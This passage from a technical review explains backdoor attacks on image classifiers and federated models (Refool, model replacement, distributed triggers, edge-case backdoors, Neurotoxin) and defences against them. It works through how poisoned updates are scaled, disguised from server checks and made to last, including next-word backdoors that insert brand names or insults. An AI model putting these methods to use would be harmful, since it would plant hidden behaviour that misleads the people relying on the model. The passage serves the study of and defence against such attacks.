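The two fine-tuning tests differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The frozen layers are an obvious possible cause, but a result from Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, makes that less certain. They discarded the training images they suspected of being poisoned, then used the rest to fine-tune a BadNets model with a 100% success rate. Retraining only the last layers reduced the success rate to 22.33%, while retraining all layers left it at 99.12%. Some poisoned images may have remained in their data, which could have caused the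 fully retrained network to keep the backdoor.

The random changes to the images also seem to matter. In an appendix, Li, Lyu and colleagues tested two of them separately. Cutout, which masks a small square of each image, left Refool's success rate at 91.86%. Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, reduced it to 8.76%. A blended pair looks much like a photograph with a reflection, so Mixup may teach the model that a faint second picture does not indicate the target class. When Liu, Ma and colleagues had earlier used Mixup while training on the poisoned data, the success rate stayed at 87.08%.

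The 8.76% in the appendix also appears in the main results for mode connectivity repair, and the two clean accuracies, 77.84% and 78.84%, differ by exactly one point. One of these entries may be a copying error.

A common test setup would help separate these effects. *BackdoorBench* (2024) provides one for backdoor research in general, with 20 attacks and 32 defences in the same software. It evaluates 11,492 attack-defence pairs, using five poisoning rates, four models and four datasets.

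### Defences that go beyond fine-tuning

Neural Attention Distillation starts with a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model, called the teacher. It then fine-tunes the original model, the student, while pushing it to respond to the same parts of each image as the teacher. At several depths in the network, the method squares the neurons' outputs at each image position and adds them up, which gives a map of where the network responds most strongly. The student pays a penalty for the difference between the two maps:

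$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}} = \left\| \frac{A_T}{\|A_T\|_2} - \frac{A_S}{\|A_S\|_2} \right\|_2$$

Here $A_T$ and $A_S$ are the teacher's and the student's maps, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. If the teacher's map is (3, 4) and the student's is (4, 3), both have length 5. Dividing each map by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the penalty is about 0.28. The student must also still classify the clean images correctly.

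This reduced Refool's success rate to 3.18%, with clean accuracy at 80.73%. Fine-tuning had already lowered the success rate to 14.38%, which was most of the improvement over the undefended model. Li, Lyu and colleagues chose the weight of the penalty separately for each attack. A real defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success, and would have to choose the weight without that information. The fine-tuning result doesn't depend on this weight.

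Mode connectivity repair, which reached 8.76%, trains a path of models between two endpoint models and picks one from that path. In this test, both endpoints were the same backdoored model. The repair took longer to train than Neural Attention Distillation on BadNets. With 20% of the clean data instead of 5%, both methods stopped all six attacks almost completely.

Anti-Backdoor Learning tries to train a clean model on poisoned data, whereas these defences repair a finished model. It relies on the observation that networks usually learn a trigger faster than they learn ordinary objects. During the first 20 epochs, the method pushes an example's error back up whenever it falls below a threshold. The errors of poisoned examples still tend to fall below the threshold, so the defender sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest error. In the remaining epochs, the method raises the model's error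 on those examples, which breaks the link between the trigger and the target class.

Li, Koren and colleagues tested Anti-Backdoor Learning against ten attacks, but Refool was not one of them. The most similar was Blend, which overlays another image or pattern on the whole picture. On GTSRB, the method cut Blend's success rate from 100% to 24.59%, its worst result among the five attacks tried there, which averaged 7.27%. The researchers suspect that a blended trigger looks like an artefact that clean photographs can also contain, which makes the poisoned images harder to separate. Reflections could cause the same problem. Refool's correct labels are less likely to be an obstacle, since the method reduced the success rate of SIG, another clean-label attack, to 5.13%.

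### Detection after Neural Cleanse

A scanner that looks for larger triggers than Neural Cleanse does also finds many that nobody planted. Almost any classifier will classify an image as a deer if enough of it looks like antlers. *EX-RAY* (2021) tries to filter out these natural triggers by checking whether the triggers reconstructed by another scanner, ABS, share features with the target class. If the target class is deer, a trigger that looks like antlers is probably natural. In one backdoored model, the target class was airplane, but the reconstructed trigger contained parts of a triangular road sign, because the attack had used a reflection of such a sign.

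The test used five CIFAR-10 models with reflection backdoors and 20 clean models. The trigger size limit for ABS was 256 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image. ABS flagged all five backdoored models, but also 17 of the clean ones. With the added filter, it still flagged all five but only three clean models, which raised its accuracy from 32% to 88%.

Three false alarms in 20 would still be a problem for someone checking many models. If one model in 100 had a backdoor and these rates held, a scan of 100 models would produce about 15 false alarms and one correct one. The sample is also too small for a precise estimate. An attacker who knows about the filter can weaken it. In a test with a patch trigger, training the model to evade *EX-RAY* raised the false alarm rate to 65% but reduced clean accuracy from 89% to 82%.

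*BEAGLE* (2023) takes a different approach, in which the defender learns from attacks that someone has already caught. The method separates each captured image into a clean picture and a trigger. For a reflection, it treats each pixel as a mixture of the two:

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$$

where $x'$ is the captured pixel, $x$ the clean one, $t$ the trigger pixel and $m$ the trigger's share. If $x$ is 0.60, $t$ is 0.50 and $m$ is 0.3, the captured pixel is 0.57. A defender who has estimated $t$ and $m$ can reverse the calculation: (0.57 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.60. The method then groups similar triggers and builds a scanner for each group.

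The evaluation covers ten attacks, including reflection. The defender has ten images with the trigger and 100 clean images per model. For each of the more complex attacks, including reflection, the defender also has five other models with the same kind of backdoor. The defence could help an organisation that has already seen a reflection attack, but not the first victim, who has no captured images.

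The 2020 claim that reflection backdoors resist defences now holds only for particular defences. Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to reflections, and pruning left the attack mostly intact in both tests. But at least on GTSRB, a defender with a small set of clean images can remove most of the backdoor by fine-tuning with suitable settings. For the other datasets, the evidence on removal comes mainly from Refool's own paper.

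### Real glass and other physical triggers

Refool used the same pictures, with the same ranges of brightness and blur, to simulate reflections in training and testing. Reflections from real glass might not match the training ones as closely, because their strength depends on the camera's angle and the light on both sides of the glass, and their content depends on what happens to be in front of it. An attacker would have to arrange a suitable scene there or edit the image file before it reached the model.

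*Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied reflection backdoors to models that process both camera images and text. It also blended the reflections in digitally, at 10% to 30% strength in a tenth of the training images by default. The main experiments altered only the front camera's images and used the same front-view trigger in training and testing. Neither this study nor Refool's shows whether a backdoor trained on simulated reflections would respond to real windscreen reflections.

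The evidence is better for physical objects. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven everyday objects as triggers, and used them to poison three common face-recognition networks. The objects were in front of the camera, so the attacker did not need to edit the images. The researchers concluded that such attacks work and are a realistic threat, though the model's sensitivity limits which objects can serve as triggers. Abbasi and colleagues add that physical triggers such as sunglasses, stickers and T-shirts depend on placement, viewpoint and image quality. Reflections might depend less on placement, since they can cover the whole image, but more on lighting.

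The camera can also be a trigger. *Physical Invisible Backdoor Based on Camera Imaging* (Qian, 2023) describes a model that gives the target label to any photograph taken with one particular phone. The attacker doesn't alter the pixels, and the paper reports that the attack works in the physical world. However, the attack relies on a specially designed network, so the attacker needs more control than Refool requires.

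Defenders have made some progress against physical triggers. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) present a method for identifying the object that triggers a backdoored face recogniser. Its top five guesses included the correct trigger, such as green sunglasses or a red hat, 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a simple brute-force search. A reflection would be harder to identify this way because it has no fixed shape or colour.

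### Accidental activation

A reflection backdoor that worked with real glass could also be triggered by accident, because cameras behind windscreens and shop windows record unplanned reflections. If these activated the backdoor, the model would repeatedly misclassify images as the same class, which could lead someone to discover the backdoor. A backdoor that ordinary reflections did not activate would stay better hidden, but the attacker would have to supply a suitable reflection each time.

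Liu, Ma and colleagues tested only the reflections they had selected and did not report how often natural ones produced the target class. Their CTSRD result suggests that a model can learn something shared by many reflections. The road-sign shapes that *EX-RAY* recovered suggest that a model can also learn the content of a particular reflected picture. In that case, other reflections might have no effect.

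Clean accuracy can't settle whether natural reflections trigger the backdoor. If one test image in 100 contained a natural reflection and the backdoor misfired on all of them, accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. Misfires on this scale could easily go unnoticed among the small losses in Refool's main experiments. The larger losses for two other target classes on GTSRB might include some misfires, but the paper does not show whether the extra errors went to the target class.

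A direct test would run a backdoored model and a clean one on the same photographs with natural reflections, and compare how often each predicted the target class. The clean model is necessary because reflections can make it misclassify images too. Krčo and colleagues similarly checked how often other speakers triggered their speech backdoor.

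## How one participant can replace a federated model

Refool's attacker only places altered images in a training set, but a participant in federated learning does part of the training and can send the server any numbers it likes. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues used this freedom in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) for an attack they call model replacement. One participant multiplies its update by a large factor so that averaging doesn't cancel it out, and a single round is enough to replace the global model with one the attacker trained.

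The attacker could, for example, control a few phones through malware, and it can change its approach from round to round.

### The averaging rule

In round $t$, the server sends the global model $G^t$ to $m$ of the $n$ participants. Participant $i$ trains it into a local model $L_i^{t+1}$ and returns the difference between the two. The server then computes the next global model:

$$G^{t+1} = G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

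Here $\eta$ is the global learning rate, which controls how far the global model moves in each round. If $\eta = n/m$, the new global model is the plain average of the $m$ local models. A smaller value moves the global model only part of the way towards that average. With 100 participants, 10 of them selected and $\eta = 1$, each update is multiplied by 1/100, and the global model moves a tenth of the way.

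Suppose a participant trains on poisoned images, as in BadNets, and submits the result unchanged. One weight has a global value of 0.50, and the backdoor requires a value of 0.58. The participant submits an update of 0.08 for this weight, the server multiplies it by 1/100, and the weight moves to 0.5008. Honest participants may undo this small change in the next round. The attacker could try again, but the server selects a given participant in only one round out of ten on average. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that the global model quickly loses a backdoor inserted this way. The attacker has to take part often, and even then the backdoor is slow to take hold.

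### Working out what to submit

In model replacement, the attacker first trains a model $X$ that performs the normal task well and also contains the backdoor. It then works out what to submit so that the server ends up with $X$. If the attacker is participant $m$, putting $X$ in place of $G^{t+1}$ and rearranging the averaging rule gives

$$\widetilde{L}_m^{t+1} = \frac{n}{\eta}\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left(L_i^{t+1} - G^t\right)$$

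The attacker knows everything on the right except the last term, the sum of the honest updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assume that this sum is close to zero when training has nearly converged, meaning that further rounds barely improve the model. By then, the global model has learned what the participants' data have in common. The remaining updates reflect peculiarities of each participant's data, push the weights in different directions and mostly cancel. Without the last term, the submission is

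$$\widetilde{L}_m^{t+1} \approx \gamma\left(X - G^t\right) + G^t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

In the example, $n$ is 100 and $\eta$ is 1, so $\gamma$ is 100. The attacker wants to move the weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and therefore submits 100 × 0.08 + 0.50 = 8.50. The server multiplies the difference from the global value, 8.00, by 1/100 and adds the result to 0.50, which gives 0.58. The attacker does the same for every weight in the model.

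The honest updates do not have to cancel perfectly. If the other nine add up to 0.20, the weight ends at 0.582. But early in training, all nine are learning the same things and may move the weight in the same direction. If each raises it by 0.50, the total is 4.50 and the weight ends at 0.625, well past the value the attacker wanted.

*Attack of the Tails* (2020) justifies the scaling by assuming that each honest participant returns almost exactly the model it received. This is a stronger assumption than that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who allow individual local models to differ greatly from the global one as long as the differences cancel. In *Attack of the Tails*, the server also gives more weight to participants with more data, so an attacker who holds 500 of the selected participants' 5,000 training examples would need a scaling factor of 10.

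The factor $\gamma$ depends on how the server averages. When the server takes a plain average, $\eta = n/m$ and $\gamma$ equals $m$, the number of participants in the round. With 100 participants per round, the factor is 100 whether the system has ten thousand users or ten million. The size of the population does determine how often the server selects the attacker.

The attacker does not need the exact factor either. Half the factor in the example would move the weight halfway, to 0.54, which may be enough for the backdoor to work. In tests on word prediction, where the full factor was 100, Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw high attack success rates with smaller factors, and much larger factors did not ruin the global model's clean accuracy.

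### Semantic backdoors

Much of the work on model replacement concerns semantic backdoors, which respond to a feature of the unmodified input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image models to classify a car as a bird if the car was green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a wall with vertical stripes. They also trained next-word prediction models, like those used in phone keyboards, to complete certain phrases with a word the attacker chose. One completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", and another completed "search online using" with "Bing".

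Ordinary users activate the backdoor because nobody has to tamper with the photograph or the sentence. A company could use such a backdoor to make the model suggest its brand to strangers. The researchers argue that even one suggested word may change some users' opinion of a person, an event or a product.

"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" focuses less on backdoors with an added pixel pattern, which it calls strictly weaker than adversarial examples because an attacker who can edit the input at test time could fool an honest model without poisoning it. This goes a little too far, because one trigger can work on many images, while an adversarial change usually works on only one. But the argument does show the advantage of a semantic backdoor, which works on inputs that the attacker never sees.

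Model replacement can also insert pixel-pattern backdoors. In the group's test, plain data poisoning left the attack success rate at 10%, the same as for a model with no backdoor. Model replacement succeeded, but the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images to stop its model from classifying most images as birds. Each participant in the main experiment used only 640, so this attacker would have to find more data elsewhere.

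Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) developed another attack that boosts a single participant's update. It aims to make the model misclassify particular inputs, chosen in advance, with high confidence. For example, it might make the model label one photograph of a car as a bird, whereas the semantic backdoor is meant to work on green cars that the model has never seen. Bhagoji and colleagues' attack has no trigger and does not need to generalise. They also assume that one malicious participant acts alone, while Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider groups that coordinate their updates as well.

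### The two experiments

For the image experiment, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images among 100 simulated participants. They gave each participant a different mix of classes because real people's photographs also differ. Only the attacker had images with the backdoor feature: 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of striped walls. The researchers kept three of each for testing.

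The word-prediction experiment used public Reddit posts from November 2017. Each user with between 150 and 500 posts counted as a participant, which gave 83,293 participants with an average of 247 posts each. Predicting the next word is much harder than classifying CIFAR-10 images because many different words can follow the same opening words. A clean accuracy of about 19% was therefore normal for this model.

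| | CIFAR-10 | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 100 | 83,293 |
| Selected per round | 10 | 100 |
| Model | ResNet18, an image classifier with 2.7 million weights | LSTM, a network that reads text word by word, with 10 million weights |
| Global learning rate $\eta$ | 1 | 800 |
| Scaling factor $\gamma$ | 100 | 100 (rounded) |
| Rounds before the attack | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Clean accuracy before the attack | 92% | 19% |

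In the single-round test, the server selected one malicious participant once. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% in both experiments, and clean accuracy did not fall. Data poisoning without the scaling did not insert the backdoor in one round.

One update could also insert several backdoors, although the update was then larger, which was a disadvantage for the attacker. The group trained a model on ten trigger sentences at once and submitted it in a single round. The global model then predicted the attacker's chosen word at least 90% of the time for every sentence, while clean accuracy fell by less than one percent.

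The image results are based on very few photographs. To measure success, the group rotated and cropped the three test images for each feature to make 1,000 versions. A score near 100% therefore shows that the backdoor works on many variations of three new pictures. It is weaker evidence that the model would misclassify green cars in general, which vary in shape and setting.

### How quickly the backdoor fades

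After the attack, honest participants keep training the global model and gradually overwrite the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues followed each model for 95 rounds after a single attack and found large differences between triggers, with the striped wall working better than the green cars. They suspect that green cars look more like the honest participants' images, so ordinary training changes the model's response to them sooner.

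Sentence backdoors varied in a similar way. The model tended to forget a backdoor sooner if the sentence began with a common phrase or the attacker's chosen ending was a rare word. This is probably because honest users often continue common phrases in other ways, which teaches the model to do the same. One of the weaker backdoors, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", still stayed effective for more than 20 rounds.

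In the image experiment, the success rate fell steeply soon after the attack and then rose again. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's small training steps, which produced a backdoored model close to the current global one. Most models near that backdoored model do not contain the backdoor, so it largely disappeared when honest participants took larger steps. But the attack had already moved the global model toward the backdoor, and further training often restored it.

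The word-prediction model had no such dip. About 94% of its weights are word embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a word. Participants update only the embeddings of words in their own posts, so the weights for a rare trigger can stay almost unchanged for many rounds.

A backdoor's fading matters more when the server rarely selects the attacker. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the server selects a given participant once every ten rounds on average, so a single attacker can renew the backdoor before it disappears. In the Reddit experiment, the average wait between selections is about 833 rounds. If a backdoor lasted 100 rounds there, an attacker with one participant could keep it in the model at most about an eighth of the time.

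### How many participants the attacker needs

An attacker who controls more participants is selected for training more often, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues varied the share of participants under the attacker's control and averaged the attack success rate over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with one participant (1% of the total) did as well as data poisoning with twenty (20%).

On Reddit, 0.01% of the participants, or about eight people, were enough for model replacement to reach an average success rate of 50%. The group writes in the introduction that data poisoning would need 400 participants, about 0.5% of the total, but in the results they put it at 2.5%, or about 2,080. Model replacement would therefore need about 50 or 250 times fewer participants, depending on the figure used. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2020) published the work under the same title at AISTATS, a conference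 on artificial intelligence and statistics. The abstract of that version includes neither figure, only the conclusion that model replacement greatly outperforms data poisoning.

The 50% average is also hard to reconcile with random selection. If the server picks 100 of 83,293 participants at random in each round, it picks one of the attacker's eight about once in 104 rounds. Over 100 rounds, it has about a 38% chance of picking none of them. Even a backdoor that never faded would be present in only about 36% of those rounds on average. The reported figure probably depends on a different way of counting, such as starting the average at the first poisoned round. A safer reading is that it measures how well the attacker's eight participants do once the server has selected one of them.

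### Training a model to look ordinary

A scaled update is much larger than an ordinary one, so a server that could inspect single updates might reject it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed a method called constrain-and-scale for this situation. Training normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss, a number that measures its errors. The attacker adds a second term that measures how unusual the model looks:

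$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on the normal task and the backdoor together, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how anomalous the model would appear to the server, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, a model with an error term of 0.1 and an anomaly term of 0.9 has a total loss of 0.5. A second model with terms of 0.2 and 0.4 has a total loss of 0.3, so training favours the second model even though it makes more errors.

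The anomaly term can represent any test that the attacker knows, such as the distance between the submitted model and the current global one. The researchers assume that the attacker knows the server's test, following the principle in cryptography that a system should not depend on keeping its method secret. They found a simpler method more effective when the server checks only the size of the update. The attacker trains the backdoored model without the anomaly term, then scales it up only as far as the server's limit allows.

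Neither method removes the trade-off between looking normal and inserting a strong backdoor. For some tasks, a single malicious model may not reach a high attack success rate if it has to stay close to the global model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that several participants could achieve more together while each submitted a less unusual update.

### Is the attack realistic?

Critics mainly object that model replacement produces conspicuously large updates and that it works best late in training, but a participant cannot choose when the server selects it.

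*Curse or Redemption?* (2021) objects that a server can detect scaled weights as outliers because of their size. In its experiments, scaling by factors of 5 and 10 raised the attack success rate only slightly and reduced the model's accuracy, whereas Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that scaling gave the attacker a large advantage. Scaling helps less when ordinary poisoned updates already succeed, and it can do more damage if the honest updates have not yet begun to cancel each other out. Either could contribute to the different results.

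Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that federated learning is supposed to use secure aggregation, which prevents the server from seeing individual updates. They also argue that inspecting updates would work poorly even if it were possible, because honest participants have very different data and therefore send very different models. They trained a CIFAR-10 global model with 91% accuracy for 100 more rounds, and 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. A server that rejected every poor model would lose many honest contributions.

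Secure aggregation prevents the server from inspecting individual updates, but the server still sees their sum. If the updates for one weight normally add up to about 0.20 and suddenly add up to 8.00, the server could notice the change but not identify who caused it. An attacker could make the change less obvious by training the backdoored model to stay close to the global model.

*Curse or Redemption?* also claims that privacy protections make scaling difficult in practice, citing work on differential privacy and secure aggregation. The claim is reasonable for differential privacy, which limits how much any participant can contribute, but secure aggregation alone hides the size of an update without restricting it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes clipping, which shrinks updates above a set size, as a defence against unconstrained model replacement. It then considers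 an attacker who trains within the limit. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that Krum, a rule that picks one typical update instead of averaging, makes their attack easier.

The size of the update also depends on the backdoor. With a scaling factor of 80, completing "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required an update of length 53.3, measured over the changes to all weights. Using the much rarer word "palatable" increased the length to 89.5. When the attacker kept "delicious" but changed "is" to the less common word "tastes", the length fell to 26.7. A size limit would therefore stop some backdoors more easily than others.

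The objection about timing arises because the derivation assumes that honest updates nearly cancel. *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) repeats the advice that the scaling attack should start only once the global model is close to convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this by inserting the "delicious" backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds, when honest updates were large and pointed in similar directions, quickly disappeared. Those inserted after the first 1,000 rounds tended to last a long time, so 90% of the run was favourable to the attacker. However, this test used only one backdoor sentence, and other backdoors faded at different rates.

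The researchers add that participants continue to update a federated model after people have started using it. The attacker therefore has repeated chances for as long as the model is updated, and does not need to know when its turn will come. People may also start using a model before it has converged, so even a short-lived backdoor from an early round could do harm.

Having more chances to insert a backdoor does not make each one last longer. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) argues that other users' updates quickly outweigh an individual attacker's, and that earlier attacks need many updates in succession because they ignore what other users will do next. Single-round attacks show that one update can be enough to insert a backdoor, but a lone attacker among 83,293 participants would usually wait hundreds of rounds for a chance to restore it. Later researchers have therefore looked for backdoors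 that honest training is less likely to overwrite.

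## How federated backdoors are divided, adapted and made to last

Model replacement can insert a backdoor in one round, but it requires an unusually large update, and honest participants' updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. Later attacks split the backdoor across several participants, use inputs that are rare in honest participants' data or weights that their training rarely changes, or adapt the trigger as the model changes. Most of these attacks manipulate both the participant's data and its update. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes the usual order, in which the attacker trains a local model on poisoned data and then alters that model to make the attack more effective.

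### One trigger split among several participants

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) proposed the distributed backdoor attack, in which several participants each train on a different part of the trigger. For example, the whole trigger might be four small rectangles near the corner of an image. Each of four participants adds one rectangle to some of its images and gives them the same target label. No participant trains on an image with all four rectangles, but the attacker uses all four at test time. The researchers argue that using a smaller pattern for each participant makes the attack less noticeable. In their tests, it also got past two averaging rules designed to resist malicious updates.

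The group tested the attack on loan records and on the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They compared it with a centralised attack that trains on the whole trigger. To keep the comparison fair, they matched the total amount of altered data to within 4% and left out test examples that already belonged to the target class.

When every attacker took part in every round, the distributed attack always had the higher success rate. This setting makes both attacks easier, because four of the ten participants in each round were attackers.

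In a second set of tests, each attacker sent only one scaled update. On MNIST, the four distributed attackers sent theirs in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the centralised attacker sent its update in round 18. Both attacks had a high success rate at first. After 50 more rounds, the distributed attack still succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the centralised one. The distributed attackers had sent four scaled updates in total and the centralised attacker one, so part of the difference may come from the extra updates rather than from splitting the trigger.

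The whole trigger also worked better than any of its parts, and it could work well even when some parts rarely worked alone. This is probably because a network adds up evidence for each class. Suppose an image's true class leads the target class by 3 points, and each rectangle adds 4 points to the target class just after the attack. Any one rectangle is enough to change the answer. If honest training later reduces each contribution to 1 point, no rectangle works alone, but all four together still add 4 points and change the answer. Real networks don't add contributions this neatly, but the example fits Xie and colleagues' further finding that the whole trigger outlasted each of its parts.

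Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Model Replacement*, make the trigger harder to see by using a neural network to hide a message as faint noise in one half of an image. Noise in each half has its own target class, and noise in both halves has a third. Unlike the distributed attack, this one trains the model on the combined trigger as well as on its parts.

### Inputs that honest participants rarely have

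A backdoor lasts longer if honest participants have no data that would correct it. *Attack of the Tails* builds on this with edge-case backdoors, which make a model misjudge inputs that look easy but hardly ever occur in the training data. Formally, every input $x$ in the attacker's set must satisfy

$$0 < P_X(x) \le p$$

where $P_X(x)$ is the probability of drawing that input and $p$ is a small number. If $p$ is 0.0001, a given input turns up at most five times in 50,000 draws on average. The definition excludes inputs with zero probability because a detector can recognise them more easily.

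The researchers tried five such backdoors:

| Dataset | Rare input | False output | Model | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" | VGG-9, an image classifier | 200 |
| EMNIST, handwritten characters | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" | LeNet, a small image classifier | 3,383 |
| ImageNet | People in traditional Cretan costume | A randomly chosen class | VGG-11, a larger relative of VGG-9 | 1,000 |
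| Sentiment140, a collection of tweets | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" | LSTM | 1,948 |
| Reddit | Sentences about Athens | An unfavourable next word | LSTM | 80,000 |

CIFAR-10 contains many airplanes but no Southwest Airlines planes. The group found 245 photographs of them online, used 196 for the attack and 49 for testing, and added rotated copies of each. The test therefore covers more distinct pictures than that of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, who used three per feature.

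The attack worked when 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. Plain data poisoning, without a manipulated update, was sometimes enough to insert an edge-case backdoor, though it had done badly in the model replacement experiments. It took longer when the attacker participated less often.

To check why these backdoors work, the researchers gave some of the rare inputs to honest participants with the correct labels. The attacker held all of the rare examples in one version, half in another and a tenth in a third. In all five tasks, the attack became less effective as honest participants received more of these examples, though it was still fairly strong when the attacker held half. This supports the idea that honest training on the same inputs erases the backdoor. It also means the attacker has to guess which inputs are missing from other participants' data.

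A rare trigger is little use to an attacker who wants to affect many people. *Attack of the Tails* acknowledges this and argues that the harm would fall mainly on small groups, such as people who have unusual handwriting or wear certain ethnic dress.

The paper also gives a mathematical reason to choose unusual inputs. Suppose that small adversarial changes, each of size at most $\varepsilon$, can fool an honest network on every input in the attacker's set. The attacker can then get the same wrong answers on the unchanged inputs by altering the weights of one layer, $W_l$, by a limited amount:

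$$\|W_l - W_l'\| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho_l}$$

Here $W_l'$ is the altered layer, $|D_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of inputs in the attacker's set, and $\rho_l$ is larger when the layer responds more distinctly to different inputs. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, 100 inputs and $\rho_l = 4$, a change of size 0.5 is enough. A second bound sets a minimum size for the change, which is large if the layer responds to a backdoor input almost as it does to an ordinary one, because the altered weights must then separate two nearly identical responses. This problem is less likely with rare inputs. But the proof requires the layer to have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, including ordinary ones, which is unrealistic for a large training set.

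*Attack of the Tails* uses graphs to show how long its backdoors last. A later paper that used some of the same triggers gives the clearest counts of how many rounds backdoors last.

### Weights that honest participants rarely change

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, protect the backdoor by choosing which weights carry it. They rely on the observation that most of an honest update's size is concentrated in a small share of the weights. The attacker looks at how the global model changed in the previous round and assumes that honest participants will mostly change the same weights next time. It then trains the backdoor without changing those weights:

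$$\Delta_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \in S \\ d_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_j$ is the change the attacker's training would make to weight $j$, $S$ is the set of weights that changed most in the previous round, and $\Delta_j$ is the change the attacker actually makes.

Suppose that four weights changed by 0.90, 0.01, 0.40 and 0.02 in the previous round, and that the attacker's training would change them by 0.10, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. If the attacker avoids the first and third weights, which changed most, it changes the four by 0, 0.20, 0 and 0.30. If honest participants again change mainly the first and third weights, they will leave most of the backdoor intact. The attacker's training is slower because it can change fewer weights, and avoiding too many makes the backdoor less durable than an ordinary one.

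Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which the attack success rate stays above a threshold, usually 50%. In their tests, the server limited the size of every update so that no single update could replace the whole model. One malicious participant therefore took part in each of at least 40 rounds. The table shows lifespans for a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts, first for an ordinary attack and then for Neurotoxin. The triggers were sentence openings about people of certain nationalities, people of certain skin colours, and roads in certain places, which the model completed with insults.

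| Trigger | 40 rounds with the attacker present | 60 rounds | 80 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 11 → 67 | 18 → 110 | 44 → 197 | 55 → 235 |
| Skin colour | 17 → 70 | 25 → 105 | 78 → 123 | 108 → 173 |
| Roads | 18 → 54 | 63 → 147 | 124 → 235 | 159 → 173 |

After 40 attack rounds, Neurotoxin's backdoors lasted three to six times as long as ordinary ones. After 100, they lasted about four times as long for the phrases about nationality but only 9% longer for the phrases about roads. The roads set includes a phrase about Athens from the edge-case experiments. With the ordinary attack, backdoors using this set lasted hardly longer than the others after 40 attack rounds, but clearly longer after 100. Rare wording therefore seems to help most once the attacker has had time to establish the backdoor.

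Neurotoxin extended a backdoor's lifespan more when the trigger was short and common. With 80 attack rounds, shortening a three-word trigger to a single common word cut the ordinary backdoor's lifespan from 78 rounds to 32, while the Neurotoxin backdoor's lifespan barely changed, from 123 to 122. The ordinary backdoor's decline fits Bagdasaryan and colleagues' finding that models tend to forget a backdoor sooner when its trigger begins with a common phrase.

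Neurotoxin generally made the image backdoors last longer. In one test, the attacker relabelled ordinary images of one class as another. The backdoor's lifespan rose from 943 rounds to 1,723 on CIFAR-100, and from 116 to either 279 or 405 on CIFAR-10. The paper gives both CIFAR-10 figures, which may come from runs that avoided different shares of the weights. For the Southwest planes on CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin roughly doubled the lifespan. With the Swedish sevens, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 50% for thousands of rounds, too long for the researchers to measure a lifespan. The improvement was small on a harder version of EMNIST with letters as well as digits.

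Zhang and colleagues also measured how sharply the backdoor's error rises when the model's weights change. On CIFAR-10, the steepest curvature was 899 with the ordinary attack and 210 with Neurotoxin. A lower value means small changes from honest training do less damage to the backdoor, which is consistent with the Neurotoxin backdoor lasting longer.

The drop in clean accuracy depended on the task. On Reddit, it was less than one percentage point. In the CIFAR-10 test with ordinary images, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 62.34% during the attack, compared with 65.16% for the ordinary attack, and recovered as training continued. The starting accuracy was well below the 92% in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, so this model still had much room to improve.

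The lifespans also depend on the attacker taking part very often. It is one of the ten participants in each of a series of consecutive rounds, although it sends only about 0.2% to 1% of all updates over the whole training run. If the server chose participants at random, an attacker would need to control about 10% of all clients to average one per round. In a test where the attacker took part only every second round, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 11 and Neurotoxin's from 70 to 51.

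### Triggers that change with the model

An attacker can also adapt the trigger to the model. In ordinary poisoning, the trigger stays fixed and training changes the weights until the model responds to it. An attacker who optimises the trigger holds the weights still and looks for a pattern that works better:

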